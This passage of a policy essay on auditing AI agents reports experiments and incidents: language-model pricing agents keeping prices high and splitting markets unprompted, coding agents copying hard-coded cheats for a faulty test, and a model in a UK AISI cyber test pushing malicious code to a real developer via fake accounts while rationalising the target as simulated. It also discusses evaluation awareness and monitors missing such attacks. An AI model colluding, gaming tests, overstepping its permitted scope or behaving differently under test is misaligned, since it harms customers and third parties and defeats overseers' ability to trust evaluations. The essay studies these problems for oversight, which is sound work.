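The first version of the study appeared in January 2024. In the August 2026 version, Fish and colleagues report the same pattern with a newer model, GPT-5.2, set to a high level of reasoning. The pattern also persisted when they added random changes in demand, gave one firm a more popular product or used different kinds of pricing agent. A better model therefore doesn't necessarily compete harder, and it may be better at working out why a price war would reduce profits.

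In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), competing agents chose how much of several products to supply and divided the market between them, again without instructions to do so or direct communication. An auditor who looked only for matching prices could overlook two sellers that had each stopped supplying the other's main product.

The simulated markets are much simpler than real ones, but firms have begun to use generative AI for pricing. Fish and colleagues give Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace Xianyu as examples.

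### Using the agents' reasoning as evidence

Fish and colleagues could read the reasoning their language models wrote before choosing a price, a kind of evidence that Q-learning could not provide. Agents given the first version of the instructions wrote more about avoiding price wars, while those given the second wrote more about undercutting and trying new prices.

That is only a correlation. The instructions might have affected the price and the written reasoning separately, without the reasoning influencing the price. To test this, the researchers used a technique they call "implantation". They reset a simulation to an earlier point, replaced the agent's latest reasoning with a passage from another run about avoiding price wars, and let the simulation continue. The agent then charged substantially more than it had without the replacement. Passages about undercutting had the opposite effect.

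The researchers also compared each agent's prices with its competitor's earlier prices. When the competitor had set a low price, the agent tended to set low prices for several periods, though the effect gradually faded. Agents reacted more strongly under the version of the instructions that led to higher prices.

Implantation shows that the text influences the price, but not that an agent writes down every reason it has. The Anthropic model that described the wrong method of addition suggests that some agents don't. The sentences about price wars are therefore useful evidence when they appear, but their absence is not a reason for an auditor to clear an agent. Fish and colleagues also could not say what in training had made the models avoid price wars.

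### How cheating spread through teams of agents

Harmful behaviour between agents extends beyond pricing. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studies whether AI agents that write software learn to cheat from one another. It reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, counting each agent once for every round it took part in. Vaid registered the design of every experiment in advance.

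Each agent had to solve a programming problem and could check its solution against a set of tests. One test was wrong, so correct code always failed it. For example, if the task is to add two numbers, the faulty test might expect 2 + 2 to give 5. An honest agent submits code that fails the test, or stops and reports the fault. A cheating agent adds a line that returns 5 whenever the inputs are 2 and 2, which the instructions explicitly forbade.

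Some agents worked alone, while others worked in teams of four or 16 over three rounds. The teams shared a file that listed the code each member had submitted in the previous round and labelled it accepted or rejected. An automatic check accepted anything that passed the visible tests, including cheats.

| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Only the task | 7% |
| An empty team file, in the first round | 33% |
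| A team file with only honest work | 4% |
| A team file with an accepted cheat | 94% |

These figures alone might exaggerate the effect of copying. Some problems may be easier to cheat on, and agents working on them would be more likely both to see a cheat and to cheat without having seen one. Vaid therefore also planted cheats in the file and changed one feature at a time. The share of agents that cheated was 44% when the file contained no accepted cheat and 96% when it contained one.

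The starting cheating rate of 44% for agents in teams was far above the 7% for agents working alone. Vaid traced the difference to a sentence telling the teams that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. When lone agents received the same sentence, 30 of 68 cheated. The sentence was true and did not encourage anyone to break the rules, much like the reminder about long-term profit in the pricing experiment.

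In one experiment, rejecting a cheat did not stop it from spreading. A second AI model reviewed the code and approved only one of 172 cheats. Agents then saw the cheats in the shared file, nearly all labelled as rejected, and 59 of the 172 copied them anyway. Warnings worked better if they came early. After an honest teammate posted a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated if the file had not yet labelled the cheat, but 82% did if the system had already accepted it.

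Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the code of six neighbours, and planted one cheating agent in each network. On the first problem, the share of cheating agents rose from 11% to 30% over three more rounds. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. But on a second problem all 3,055 agents followed the rule, so the spread of cheating depended heavily on the task.

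Most of these results come from one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Other OpenAI models and two open models also cheated more after seeing an accepted cheat, though not equally often. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. But Vaid cites another 2026 study in which an older Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

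The experiments cover only programming problems with a faulty test, and in most of them Vaid planted the first cheat. The instructions made the violation clear and easy to recognise. An auditor of a real project would first have to discover that one of its tests was wrong.

### Would a test of one agent have found it?

Vaid argues that testing agents in isolation misses this kind of behaviour. An auditor who gave each agent a problem and an empty folder would have seen 7% cheating and might have thought the model fairly reliable. But in many of the experiments, the agent worked alone with a file that made it look as if it had a team. An auditor can do the same with a single agent if she knows what to put in the file.

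That is harder than it sounds, because she would need to include the sentence about accepted code, a working cheat, and the label marking it as approved by the system. The best source for this material is a real team's shared files. She would still have to run many agents together to measure how far a cheat spreads, since its path through a network depends on which agents see whose work.

For the Q-learning programs, testing one real program against an invented rival would have been misleading. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso paired each of their programs with nine simple rivals, some of which cooperated and some of which punished. The price index averaged 0.16, compared with 0.67 for the same programs with their usual partners. An agency that tested shop A's software against a made-up competitor could therefore have concluded that it priced competitively, while customers of the two real shops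 were paying too much.

Language-model agents may be easier to test one at a time. The agents in the pricing experiment had not trained together, and each already tended to avoid price wars because of its earlier training. An examiner could give one of them a history of high prices followed by a rival's price cut and see how it responds. The examiner should repeat the test with the instructions the firm actually uses and, if possible, with the competitor's real agent. The result could still depend on whether the model detects that it is being tested.

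### When competitors rent the same model

If many firms use one developer's model, they resemble the hotels that used Cendyn's software, because one supplier influences how all of them set prices. A single update could change all the firms' behaviour on the same day. The supplier is also the obvious place for an auditor to begin.

A model shared by competitors can keep prices high without combining their confidential data. In the pricing experiment, prices also stayed high when the firms used different kinds of pricing agent, so forcing competitors to choose different suppliers might achieve little.

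The later journal version of *Artificial Collusion* suggests another way to tell chance from agreement. It notes that the Q-learning programs started at the same moment with the same settings and the same list of prices, and concludes that real firms would probably need an explicit cartel agreement to match each other so closely. This is persuasive for Q-learning, because two hotels are unlikely to pick the same unusual program and identical settings by accident.

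Two hotels could easily rent the same popular language model, though, and both tell it to maximise long-term profit. An investigator who found identical software and nearly identical instructions would learn little about whether the hotels had agreed on anything. She would have a stronger case if each hotel adopted the model because it knew that its competitors used it and that the model tended to keep prices high when competitors shared it. The guests in the Atlantic City case alleged a similar mutual awareness.

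With a shared model, the developer can also correct a fault for everyone at once. Testing the model alone would not be enough to find the fault, because a few lines in a customer's instructions changed the prices in one experiment and a single sentence produced cheating in the other. An auditor would have to test the model with a sample of firms' real instructions, which the firms may guard as closely as Trivago guarded its formula.

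## Does an agent behave in a test as it does in use?

An auditor can rely on a test only if the agent behaves the same way once customers are using it. In 2021, the CMA considered letting auditors test algorithms in sandboxes, but warned that a sandbox might not resemble the real market and that an algorithm might act differently under test. The algorithm's behaviour could also depend on rivals' systems, and a one-off audit would go out of date.

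Test results can therefore mislead when the setting is unrepresentative, counterparts are missing, the system later changes, or the system recognises the test. Competition agencies have encountered unrepresentative settings. A mystery shopper who compares advertised prices, for example, misses the discount codes that a firm sends to selected customers. Agencies also know that systems change. The Turkish board cleared Amazon's pricing tool partly because few sellers used it at the time, and the European Commission ordered X to preserve documents about future changes to its recommendation system.

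Most of the evidence on what a test misses when it leaves out an agent's usual counterparts comes from economists. German petrol margins rose only where every competing station seemed to have adopted pricing software, and simulated pricing programs set far lower prices against invented rivals than against their usual partners. No agency appears to have run two competitors' real programs together.

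All three problems are worse with AI agents, because their inputs are open-ended, their developers often update them, and a tester can only imitate the people and other agents they deal with.

Systems that recognise a test are new to competition agencies, and the closest precedent comes from car regulation. In 2015, American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had fitted diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. Volkswagen's engineers had written that software, so investigators could look for the code and for the people who ordered it. An AI model may learn to recognise tests, which researchers call evaluation awareness, even though nobody wanted it to. In that case, investigators would have no such code or order to find.

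### A test that reached real people

A model can also make the opposite mistake and treat real people as part of a test. This happened in July 2026 at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced AI models. AISI was measuring how well several models could carry out cyberattacks by asking them to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The models had internet access because a real attacker would have it, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). AISI had also turned off the safeguards that normally block dangerous actions.

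The most serious run involved Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only by invitation. After failing to get the data by permitted means, the model submitted malicious code to a software project whose developer had nothing to do with the test, and used fake accounts to press for approval. An outsider warned that the code was malicious, but the model carried on until the run reached its limit. The developer never accepted the code, and AISI found no real-world harm.

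XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times and found 19 actions outside the permitted scope, spread over ten runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions. Some of the challenges were faulty because their instructions prohibited using the network needed for the intended solution. Mythos 5 tried to use that network in 7 of the 10 runs where it had those instructions.

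A faulty challenge is unrepresentative in one sense, because AISI never meant to set an impossible task. But customers also give agents contradictory instructions, and an auditor would want to know what the agent does when it receives them.

In its reasoning, Mythos 5 called the people it was attacking "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. If it mistook them for characters, the incident would reveal little about how it treats people it knows to be real. In August, AISI could not yet tell when the agent had understood that its actions were real, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

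### Telling the model that the target was real

In AISI's follow-up study, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested the honest-mistake explanation. They restarted the run from just before the model submitted the malicious code. An agent on a long task works partly from a written summary of what it has done so far. To this summary, the researchers added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the developer was a real person with no connection to the test and that the model was on the real internet. Another AI model imitated the internet's replies, so the attacks could not reach anyone.

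The added information did not lower the attack rate. Even with all 16 edits, Mythos 5 prepared or attempted an attack in all 25 runs. When the researchers questioned the model at the same point, after about four edits it answered more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. An explicit instruction not to attack had much more effect, but the model still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

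The model's answers would have reassured an auditor who only questioned it. Five of the six other models in the comparison also often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. The sixth, Claude Opus 5.5, did not attack. But the size of the gap between the models' answers and their behavior depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the developer was real, a clear gap remained in three models: Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

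Mythos 5 often gave bad reasons for treating the developer as simulated. The most common was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers use such assistants. Sometimes it argued that dates in 2026 showed the environment was artificial, although Anthropic had released the model in June 2026. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 types of invalid reason, all of which supported the conclusion that let the model continue. They call this "motivated reasoning". They suspect that training had rewarded the model for completing tasks whether or not its reasoning was sound, but they had no training records to check this.

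The replays may understate how much the facts mattered, because they started when the attack was under way. XenoSpectrum reports that attacks were less common when a model recognised the harm early, but that models almost never stopped once they had begun an attack. The same 16 facts might have had more effect at the start of the task.

### Better behaviour or better recognition?

To find out how common such attacks were, Järviniemi and colleagues gave eight models 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges, repeating each two to five times. Each challenge had a permitted target and began after earlier attempts had failed. They counted how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and looked in its written reasoning for an explanation when it held back.

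| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
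| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5's zero is less reassuring than Opus 4.8's. GPT-5.5 held back mostly because it had met or expected practical difficulties, so it might attack if attacking were easier. Opus 4.8's figure may also be too low, because 153 of its 200 runs ended early when the model ran out of room for text.

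Anthropic's newer models attacked much less than Mythos 5, but they also flagged the challenge much more often as a possible test of alignment, meaning whether a model respects its limits. Mythos 5 did so in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore could not tell whether the newer models were better behaved or better at recognising the test.

Anthropic's separate analysis of the July incident, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of its 43 runs. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic considered the case about as serious as an earlier one, in which Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public library of Python software. Anthropic also suggested that better alignment training may have contributed to the newer models' lower attack rates. The company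 has an interest in that explanation, but AISI's results do not contradict it, and both explanations may be partly true.

In 89% of its runs, GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in its reasoning that its tool results were fabricated. If it attacked because it knew nobody could be hurt, the 32% may overstate how often it would attack in real use. When a model behaves well because it suspects an alignment test, the test understates how often it would misbehave in real use. An auditor therefore has to ask whether the model recognised a simulation or a test of its conduct, because the two may have opposite effects on its behaviour.

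Järviniemi and colleagues recommend counting harmful actions as important evidence even if the model wrote that its surroundings were simulated. Mythos 5 had described a real developer as simulated. OpenAI has also reported such statements in 0.76% of its internal use, where the work was real.

### What system cards report

Developers publish their own test results in system cards, which describe a model's abilities and risks. In its June 2026 card, Anthropic rated the behaviour of Mythos 5 "roughly comparable" to that of Opus 4.8. In AISI's later scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of runs and Opus 4.8 in 8%. The two sets of tests measured different things, and Anthropic did disclose that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions. Still, a regulator relying on the card would not have expected such a large difference.

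Several recent cards also measure evaluation awareness. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* cites Anthropic's finding that an earlier model, Mythos Preview, privately considered whether it was being tested in about 29% of transcripts.

Anthropic used a stricter measure for Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026. An investigator with interpretability tools examined the model's internal activity during each audit conversation, and a judge scored the findings from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that awareness of the test was connected to a concrete choice the model made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. The 29% for Mythos Preview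 comes from a looser measure, so it is not comparable with these figures.

These figures do not show whether the model behaved better or worse when it recognised a test. cheema criticises the Mythos 5.2 card for giving almost no estimate of this effect. The criticism is fair, because awareness matters to an auditor only if it changes what the model does. Under Anthropic's published guidelines, its models may point out a suspected test but should behave as if the consequences may be real. A model that always behaved this way could recognise every test without making the results less useful.

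To measure how recognising a test changes a model's behaviour, the auditor should run the same scenario with and without the clues that give the test away. Comparing the runs where the model recognised the test with those where it did not would be a poor way to measure this, because the two groups may contain different scenarios. A trap that is easy to spot may also be one that any model would avoid.

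An auditor cannot make a set of runs trustworthy just by discarding those in which the model mentions a test. In its audit research, Anthropic chose its main examples from transcripts where the model did not mention being evaluated, but acknowledged that this was far from enough to settle the matter.

### What 1,000 clean runs prove

Many tests find no failure. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), for instance, found no confirmed sabotage by any of four models. How much such a result proves depends first on the number of runs.

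Suppose a shopping agent completes 1,000 test purchases and never spends money without permission. If its true failure rate is *p* and the runs are independent, the chance of 1,000 clean runs is

(1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰

This chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.3%, so that is the upper limit on the failure rate at 95% confidence. Dividing three by the number of runs, as with a clean sample of logs, gives the same figure.

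At a rate of 0.3%, the agent would make about 3,000 of every million purchases without permission. An agent that fails once in 10,000 purchases has a 90% chance of passing all 1,000 tests, but it would still fail customers about 100 times in a million purchases. To lower the upper limit to one in a million, the auditor would need about three million clean runs, which would cost £1.5 million at 50p each.

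The formula gives an upper limit of about 1% for Opus 5.5, which had no failures in AISI's 300 runs, and 0.6% for GPT-5.5, which had none in 500. Both limits are too low, because each set of runs used the same 100 scenarios several times. If a model always did the same thing in the same scenario, the repeats would add no information, and the limit would be about 3%, based on 100 scenarios without a failure.

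The calculation also assumes that the test resembles ordinary use. AISI's scenarios were much harder than most customers' requests, so nobody should expect Mythos 5 to attack outsiders in 60% of ordinary tasks. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that AISI said the July test's conditions did not reflect commercial use. An agent's failure rate depends on the tasks it receives, so a limit calculated for one mixture of tasks does not apply to another.

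Evaluation awareness weakens the evidence further. Suppose the shopping agent recognised the test in 400 of its 1,000 runs. If the auditor cannot assume that it would have behaved as well without recognising the test, only 600 runs count, and the upper limit rises to 0.5%. If the agent recognised the test in 950 runs, the limit rises to almost 6%. Even these figures may be too low, because the runs in which the agent did not recognise the test may have been the ones with the least temptation.

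More runs would not solve this problem, because even a million clean runs are very little evidence of how the agent behaves in ordinary use if it recognised the test every time.

### Repeating tests and replaying logs

The obvious remedy for audits that go out of date is to repeat them. In AISI's scenarios, three successive OpenAI models tried to deliver malicious code in 0%, 7% and 32% of runs, so a clean audit of GPT-5.5 would have been a poor guide to GPT-6 Astra. The rate for Anthropic's models fell from 60% to 0.3% between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1. A regulator that had banned Mythos 5 because of its result would have needed a new test to assess Mythos 5.1.

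The Institute for Security and Technology argues that control should depend less on tests before release and more on staged releases, live monitoring and recurrent authorisation, which would require a developer to renew its permission to operate. A law could instead require developers to report important changes and let the regulator repeat a test without a new suspicion. The law would have to define "important change" carefully, because a single sentence in the instructions greatly increased cheating in Vaid's experiments. The regulator would also need new scenarios for each test, because published ones may enter the training data of later models, which could then recognise them more easily.

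Replaying real logs makes a test more like real use. The auditor takes a task that a customer gave an agent, stops the record at a chosen point and lets a new version of the agent continue from there. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on the system card for Mythos Preview, describes Anthropic doing this with transcripts from its coding tool. The old emails and files are real, so they contain fewer of the oddities that give away an invented scenario.

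But a replay uses real data only until the agent departs from what the log records. If the original agent accepted a supplier's offer and the new one rejects it, the log does not contain the supplier's reply to the rejection, so the auditor has to simulate it. Logs also cannot cover situations that have never come up. To use replays, a regulator needs clear data protection rules and a law that makes firms keep their logs and old versions of their agents for long enough.

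### Unannounced checks

Competition officials arrive unannounced at a firm's premises so that nobody can destroy documents. An auditor of an AI agent may have to keep the check secret from the developer and also keep any sign of it out of the model's input. Notifying the developer gives it time to prepare, but the model's input need not contain any sign of the check. An auditor who poses as an ordinary customer can do both.

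It may be difficult to test an agent without it detecting the test. In April 2026, according to a summary on AISI's website, researchers put the open-source agent OpenClaw in a sandbox and tried to hide where it was running. The agent still identified AISI by name, inferred the identity of a human operator and reconstructed part of the institute's research history. An auditor would therefore need accounts, files and network addresses that look like any other customer's.

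More realistic tests pose a greater danger to outsiders. AISI has now restricted the internet access that made its cyber tests realistic, and it monitors the tests as they run. For a shopping agent, a sensible compromise between live websites and copies would be to test it on the live websites of shops that have agreed to take part, with a small spending limit.

For regular checks, an agency would want legal authority to use invented identities even where the firm's terms forbid them. It would also want a rule that bars the firm from treating suspected test accounts differently. The law should also limit what a check may do to people who have not agreed to it. Agents that work only inside a company are harder to check, because no outsider can pose as a customer. The agency would have to ask a few people at the company to slip test tasks into the ordinary work.

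### Comparing test results with field data

Records of real use can reveal a gap between how an agent behaves in tests and in use, whatever the cause. Suppose the shopping agent has passed 1,000 tests, and an auditor then checks 10,000 real purchases chosen at random. If 12 of them (0.12%) lacked permission, the two results are compatible, because an agent with that failure rate has a 30% chance of passing every test. If 80 (0.8%) lacked permission, the chance of passing every test would have been about 0.03%, so the tests almost certainly did not represent real use. The auditor would then have to find out why, perhaps by repeating the tests with customers' real instructions or with the version of the agent that made the purchases.

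This comparison requires someone to find the failures. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows how difficult that can be, even for a company searching its own records. After a scan of about 141,000 transcripts in July, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems. The scan had missed a group of transcripts, and in August the company found a fourth incident, from January. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automatic filter picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review, and the search found no other case as serious.

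In all four incidents, Anthropic's testing partner had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but had connected it to the internet by mistake. The records searched came from tests and training. A search of customers' records would be even larger and raise more privacy problems.

An agent's reasoning can also mislead a monitor. Järviniemi and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that its monitoring program would probably not have flagged one of these incidents, because Mythos 5's faulty reasoning made the attack look justified. Field data checked this way could match a test that found no problems, even though both missed the same failure. An auditor should therefore also look at complaints and reports from the people the agent contacted.

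The CMA wrote in 2021 that firms are responsible for monitoring their algorithms even if they cannot foresee everything the algorithms will do. A regulator could compare firms' field data with test results only if firms also had a duty to report failures and the same definition of a failure applied to both. Without a shared definition, a developer could count every purchase an agent made without permission during a test, but count only those that led to a complaint once the agent was in use.

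## Who can compel an AI developer, and with what skills and speed

Only a law can oblige a developer to report its agent's failures in a form the regulator chooses. Competition agencies have had similar legal powers over firms for decades, while an AI auditor must often rely on the developer's goodwill. If the agencies won their cases because they could compel firms to answer and had the staff and years to study the answers, their methods may achieve little for an auditor without those powers, staff and time.

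### How much compulsion mattered

In several investigations, people had a sound method but no power to compel evidence. The volunteers who compared Instacart's prices could not check its statement that it had assigned those prices at random. AISI had a similar problem when it tried to explain Mythos 5's bad reasoning without the model's training records. In both cases, the company held the missing evidence.

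The FTC had the opposite problem in its first study of surveillance pricing, when it could compel answers but put its questions to middlemen.

The Trivago case suggests that access to data matters more than technique. The ACCC calculated its most damaging figure with simple arithmetic, using data it could legally demand. The economists who studied German petrol stations used far more elaborate statistics, but they had no such powers and relied on a law that made every station report its prices.

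Compulsion also makes answers more reliable, because a regulator can fine a company for a false one. In 2017 the European Commission fined Facebook €110 million for misleading it during the 2014 review of the WhatsApp takeover. Facebook had said that it could not reliably match users' accounts on the two services automatically. The Commission later found that automatic matching was already technically possible in 2014 and that Facebook's staff had known this. AI auditors will often ask the same kind of question, about what a system can do, but an auditor who works by agreement cannot fine the developer for a false answer.

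### What each regulator can demand

The table compares two competition agencies with the main bodies and laws that deal specifically with advanced AI.

| Power | CMA | European Commission, competition cases | EU AI Act, general-purpose models | California and New York laws | UK AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand documents | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only the reports that each law lists | By agreement |
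| Demand new outputs | In digital markets work | No express power | Can obtain them by testing the model | No | By agreement |
| Run or order tests | Can order them in digital markets work | No express power | Can run its own | No | Runs its own, by agreement |
| Enter premises | Yes | Yes | Not under the articles on models | No | No |
| Fine for false answers | Up to 1% of worldwide turnover | Up to 1% of worldwide turnover | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations in New York | No |
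| Publish findings | Yes, without trade secrets | Yes, without trade secrets | The articles on information and testing do not provide for it | Yearly reports by state offices | Publishes some results |

The competition agencies' clearest advantage is their power to enter a firm's premises. Officials who arrive unannounced can find an internal warning that a developer left out of its reply to the agency. The EU has the strongest AI law in the table, and it goes further than ordinary competition law on testing.

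### Europe's power to test a model

Since 2 August 2025, the EU's AI Act (2024) has required developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation. Developers of the most powerful models must also test them for serious risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission enforces these rules through its AI Office, but it could not use its investigative powers or impose fines until 2 August 2026. Developers of models that were already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

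Article 91 lets the Commission demand the required documentation and any further information it needs to assess compliance. The AI Office may talk to the developer first, which could help with the "chicken-and-egg" problem of not knowing what to ask for. The written demand must state its purpose, set a deadline and mention the possible fines.

Article 92 allows the AI Office to evaluate the model itself when it cannot tell from the documents whether the developer complies, or when it wants to investigate risks that could affect the whole EU, for instance after a warning from the act's panel of independent scientists. The Commission can demand access to the model, including its source code, through an API or other technical means, and can appoint outside experts to do the testing. A developer that refuses access risks the same fine as one that gives false information.

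These powers would have helped AISI's researchers with the question they could not answer. The Commission could ask a developer how it rewarded a model during training, then test whether the model behaves as the developer's reply implies.

But Article 92 covers only the model, and many faults in agents come from what is built around it. In the pricing and cheating experiments, a few lines of instructions changed the agents' behaviour substantially. If a hotel chain writes such lines for an agent that runs on a rented model, the AI Office could test the model thoroughly without seeing them. When one company makes both the model and the system built on it, Article 75, as adopted in 2024, gives the AI Office the powers of a market surveillance authority, the kind of body that checks toys and machines for safety. EU law lets such authorities inspect a firm without notice. Agents from the large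 developers would often fall under Article 75. However, the act's strictest rules for finished systems apply only to uses that it lists as high-risk, and ordinary shopping is not one of them.

The act also has no equivalent of the British power to make a firm treat some customers differently for a trial. The AI Office can run its own test inputs through a model to learn what it does with them, but it would need the developer's help to learn how customers respond.

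### Reports to the state in California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025), took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and must publish a report on each model before releasing it. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger.

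SB 53 gives the state no power to test a model or to demand the logs behind a report. The attorney general can sue a developer that breaks its own plan or makes a materially false statement about catastrophic risk. Such a case could resemble the one against Trivago, since it would compare a company's public claim with its records. The attorney general could subpoena those records under the office's ordinary powers, but would first need a reason to suspect the claim.

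The law also leaves out most of the harm an agent might do. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. An agent that overcharged a million customers by £10 each would cost them £10 million, far below that threshold.

New York's RAISE Act has similar aims and takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and sets up an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee them. That department already supervises banks and insurers, so the new office's staff will at least have colleagues whose job is to examine companies.

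### Three federal proposals

No American federal law gives a regulator comparable powers over AI models. As of 4 December 2026, three proposals were before Congress or circulating as drafts. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, compares them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, provide for evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Stronger state laws would remain in force.

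| Proposal | Status | Distinctive feature |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan | Proposed, in a revised version | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff | Proposed | Developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft with one Republican backer | Government evaluators would work inside AI companies, and developers would be liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties |

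The SAFE AI Act comes closest to solving the problem of knowing what material to request, because its evaluators would work at the company and learn which records exist and which engineer to ask. American bank regulators already station examiners at the largest banks. Such evaluators may come to see things as the company does, but an agency can reduce that risk by moving them between companies. Most of the draft act's measures would not start until 18 months after it became law.

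A competition agency normally has to prove that a firm did something wrong. An approval rule like the MONITOR Act's would reverse this, and a developer that needed permission would have a reason to answer questions quickly. The government would still have to decide what evidence is good enough, and an agent that passes 1,000 test runs could still fail many times in use.

### The people who do the technical work

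The power to compel information is of little use to an agency that cannot understand what it receives. Agencies have hired technical staff quickly, though they started with very few. The OECD cites surveys in which 11 of 35 competition authorities had a data unit by the end of 2019, and 19 of 32 had one in 2022.

Data scientists made up 6% of the CMA's non-administrative competition staff in 2022, 5% at the European Commission's competition department, 3% at the Dutch authority and 1% at the French one. Poland had the highest share, 12%. Agencies use the term "data scientist" loosely. The Brazilian, Swiss and New Zealand authorities reported a data unit but no data scientists, Austria's 6% were IT forensic staff, and Mexico counted people who might also be lawyers or economists.

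These percentages are a poor guide to what an agency can do. Australia's ACCC has no figure because its specialists work on competition cases only part of the time, yet its staff read Trivago's code line by line. Even so, the numbers are small. In a department of 500, 6% would be 30 data scientists, who would also have to work on mergers and market studies.

The Dutch competition authority, the ACM, had a team of 15 algorithm and data experts in 2020, according to *Dutch ACM launches investigation into the potential role of algorithms in cartels* (Wiggers, Struijlaart and van Stekelenburg, 2020). The team practiced on Muziekweb, an online music library that was not suspected of wrongdoing. Muziekweb let the ACM study why its software recommended rock to one visitor and jazz to another, so that the ACM could find out what information it would need in a real investigation.

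An AI regulator could copy this exercise with few resources by asking a willing company to let the regulator's staff reconstruct one decision by one agent and note every record they had to request. If the company had deleted the log or could not say which version of the model had run, the regulator would find out before a case depended on that information.

Wiggers and colleagues also write that when a firm rents systems from outside suppliers, those suppliers have to cooperate with an ACM inquiry into the firm's conduct. The ACM considers that it may copy data held abroad as long as the firm under investigation owns, manages or uses them. Many companies that deploy an AI agent use a model that runs on another company's computers, so a rule covering the data a firm uses would reach more of their records than one covering only the data it owns. The rule would not give the ACM a copy of the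 model, which the customer can use but not download.

AISI has a stronger technical record than these teams, at least with AI agents, and it published its follow-up study of the July incident after only about three months. However, its access to developers' models depends on voluntary agreements. Developers have reasons to cooperate, since the tests may find faults before customers do and refusing would look bad. But a company that expected a damaging result could delay or limit access, and AISI could not fine it for doing so.

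### Cases that outlast the model

Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June 2026 and Mythos 5.2 in November, with Mythos 5.1 in between. That is a new version about every two and a half months. The table shows how many versions would, at that pace, appear during some well-known investigations.

| Case | Period | Length | New versions at one every 2.5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Shopping, European Commission | Opening in November 2010 to decision in June 2017 | 79 months | 32 |
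| Trivago, Australia | Information request in January 2018 to ruling in January 2020 | 24 months | 10 |
| Amazon's pricing tool, Turkey | Full investigation in October 2023 to clearance in April 2025 | 18 months | 7 |
| RealPage, US Justice Department | Lawsuit in August 2024 to proposed settlement in November 2025 | 15 months | 6 |

The comparison makes the agencies look slower at the technical work than they were, because firms contested the facts and the law and courts had to hear both sides. Nobody contested AISI's study in that way, but Anthropic's lawyers would have questioned its scenarios if the institute had proposed to fine the company 3% of its turnover.

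A new model also does not end a case about the old one. If an agent spent customers' money without permission in March, its developer can still owe them compensation in December, even if it has since released a new model. The greater harm from delay is that customers keep losing money until someone stops the practice, and the old version may be gone before an expert can test it.

An order can stay useful through many releases if it governs conduct rather than a particular system. The Australian court barred Trivago from repeating a misleading claim, and the company could not escape that order by changing its formula. RealPage's decree includes a rule for models the company has not built yet. Similarly, a regulator could order a developer to get a customer's confirmation before every purchase but let the developer decide how.

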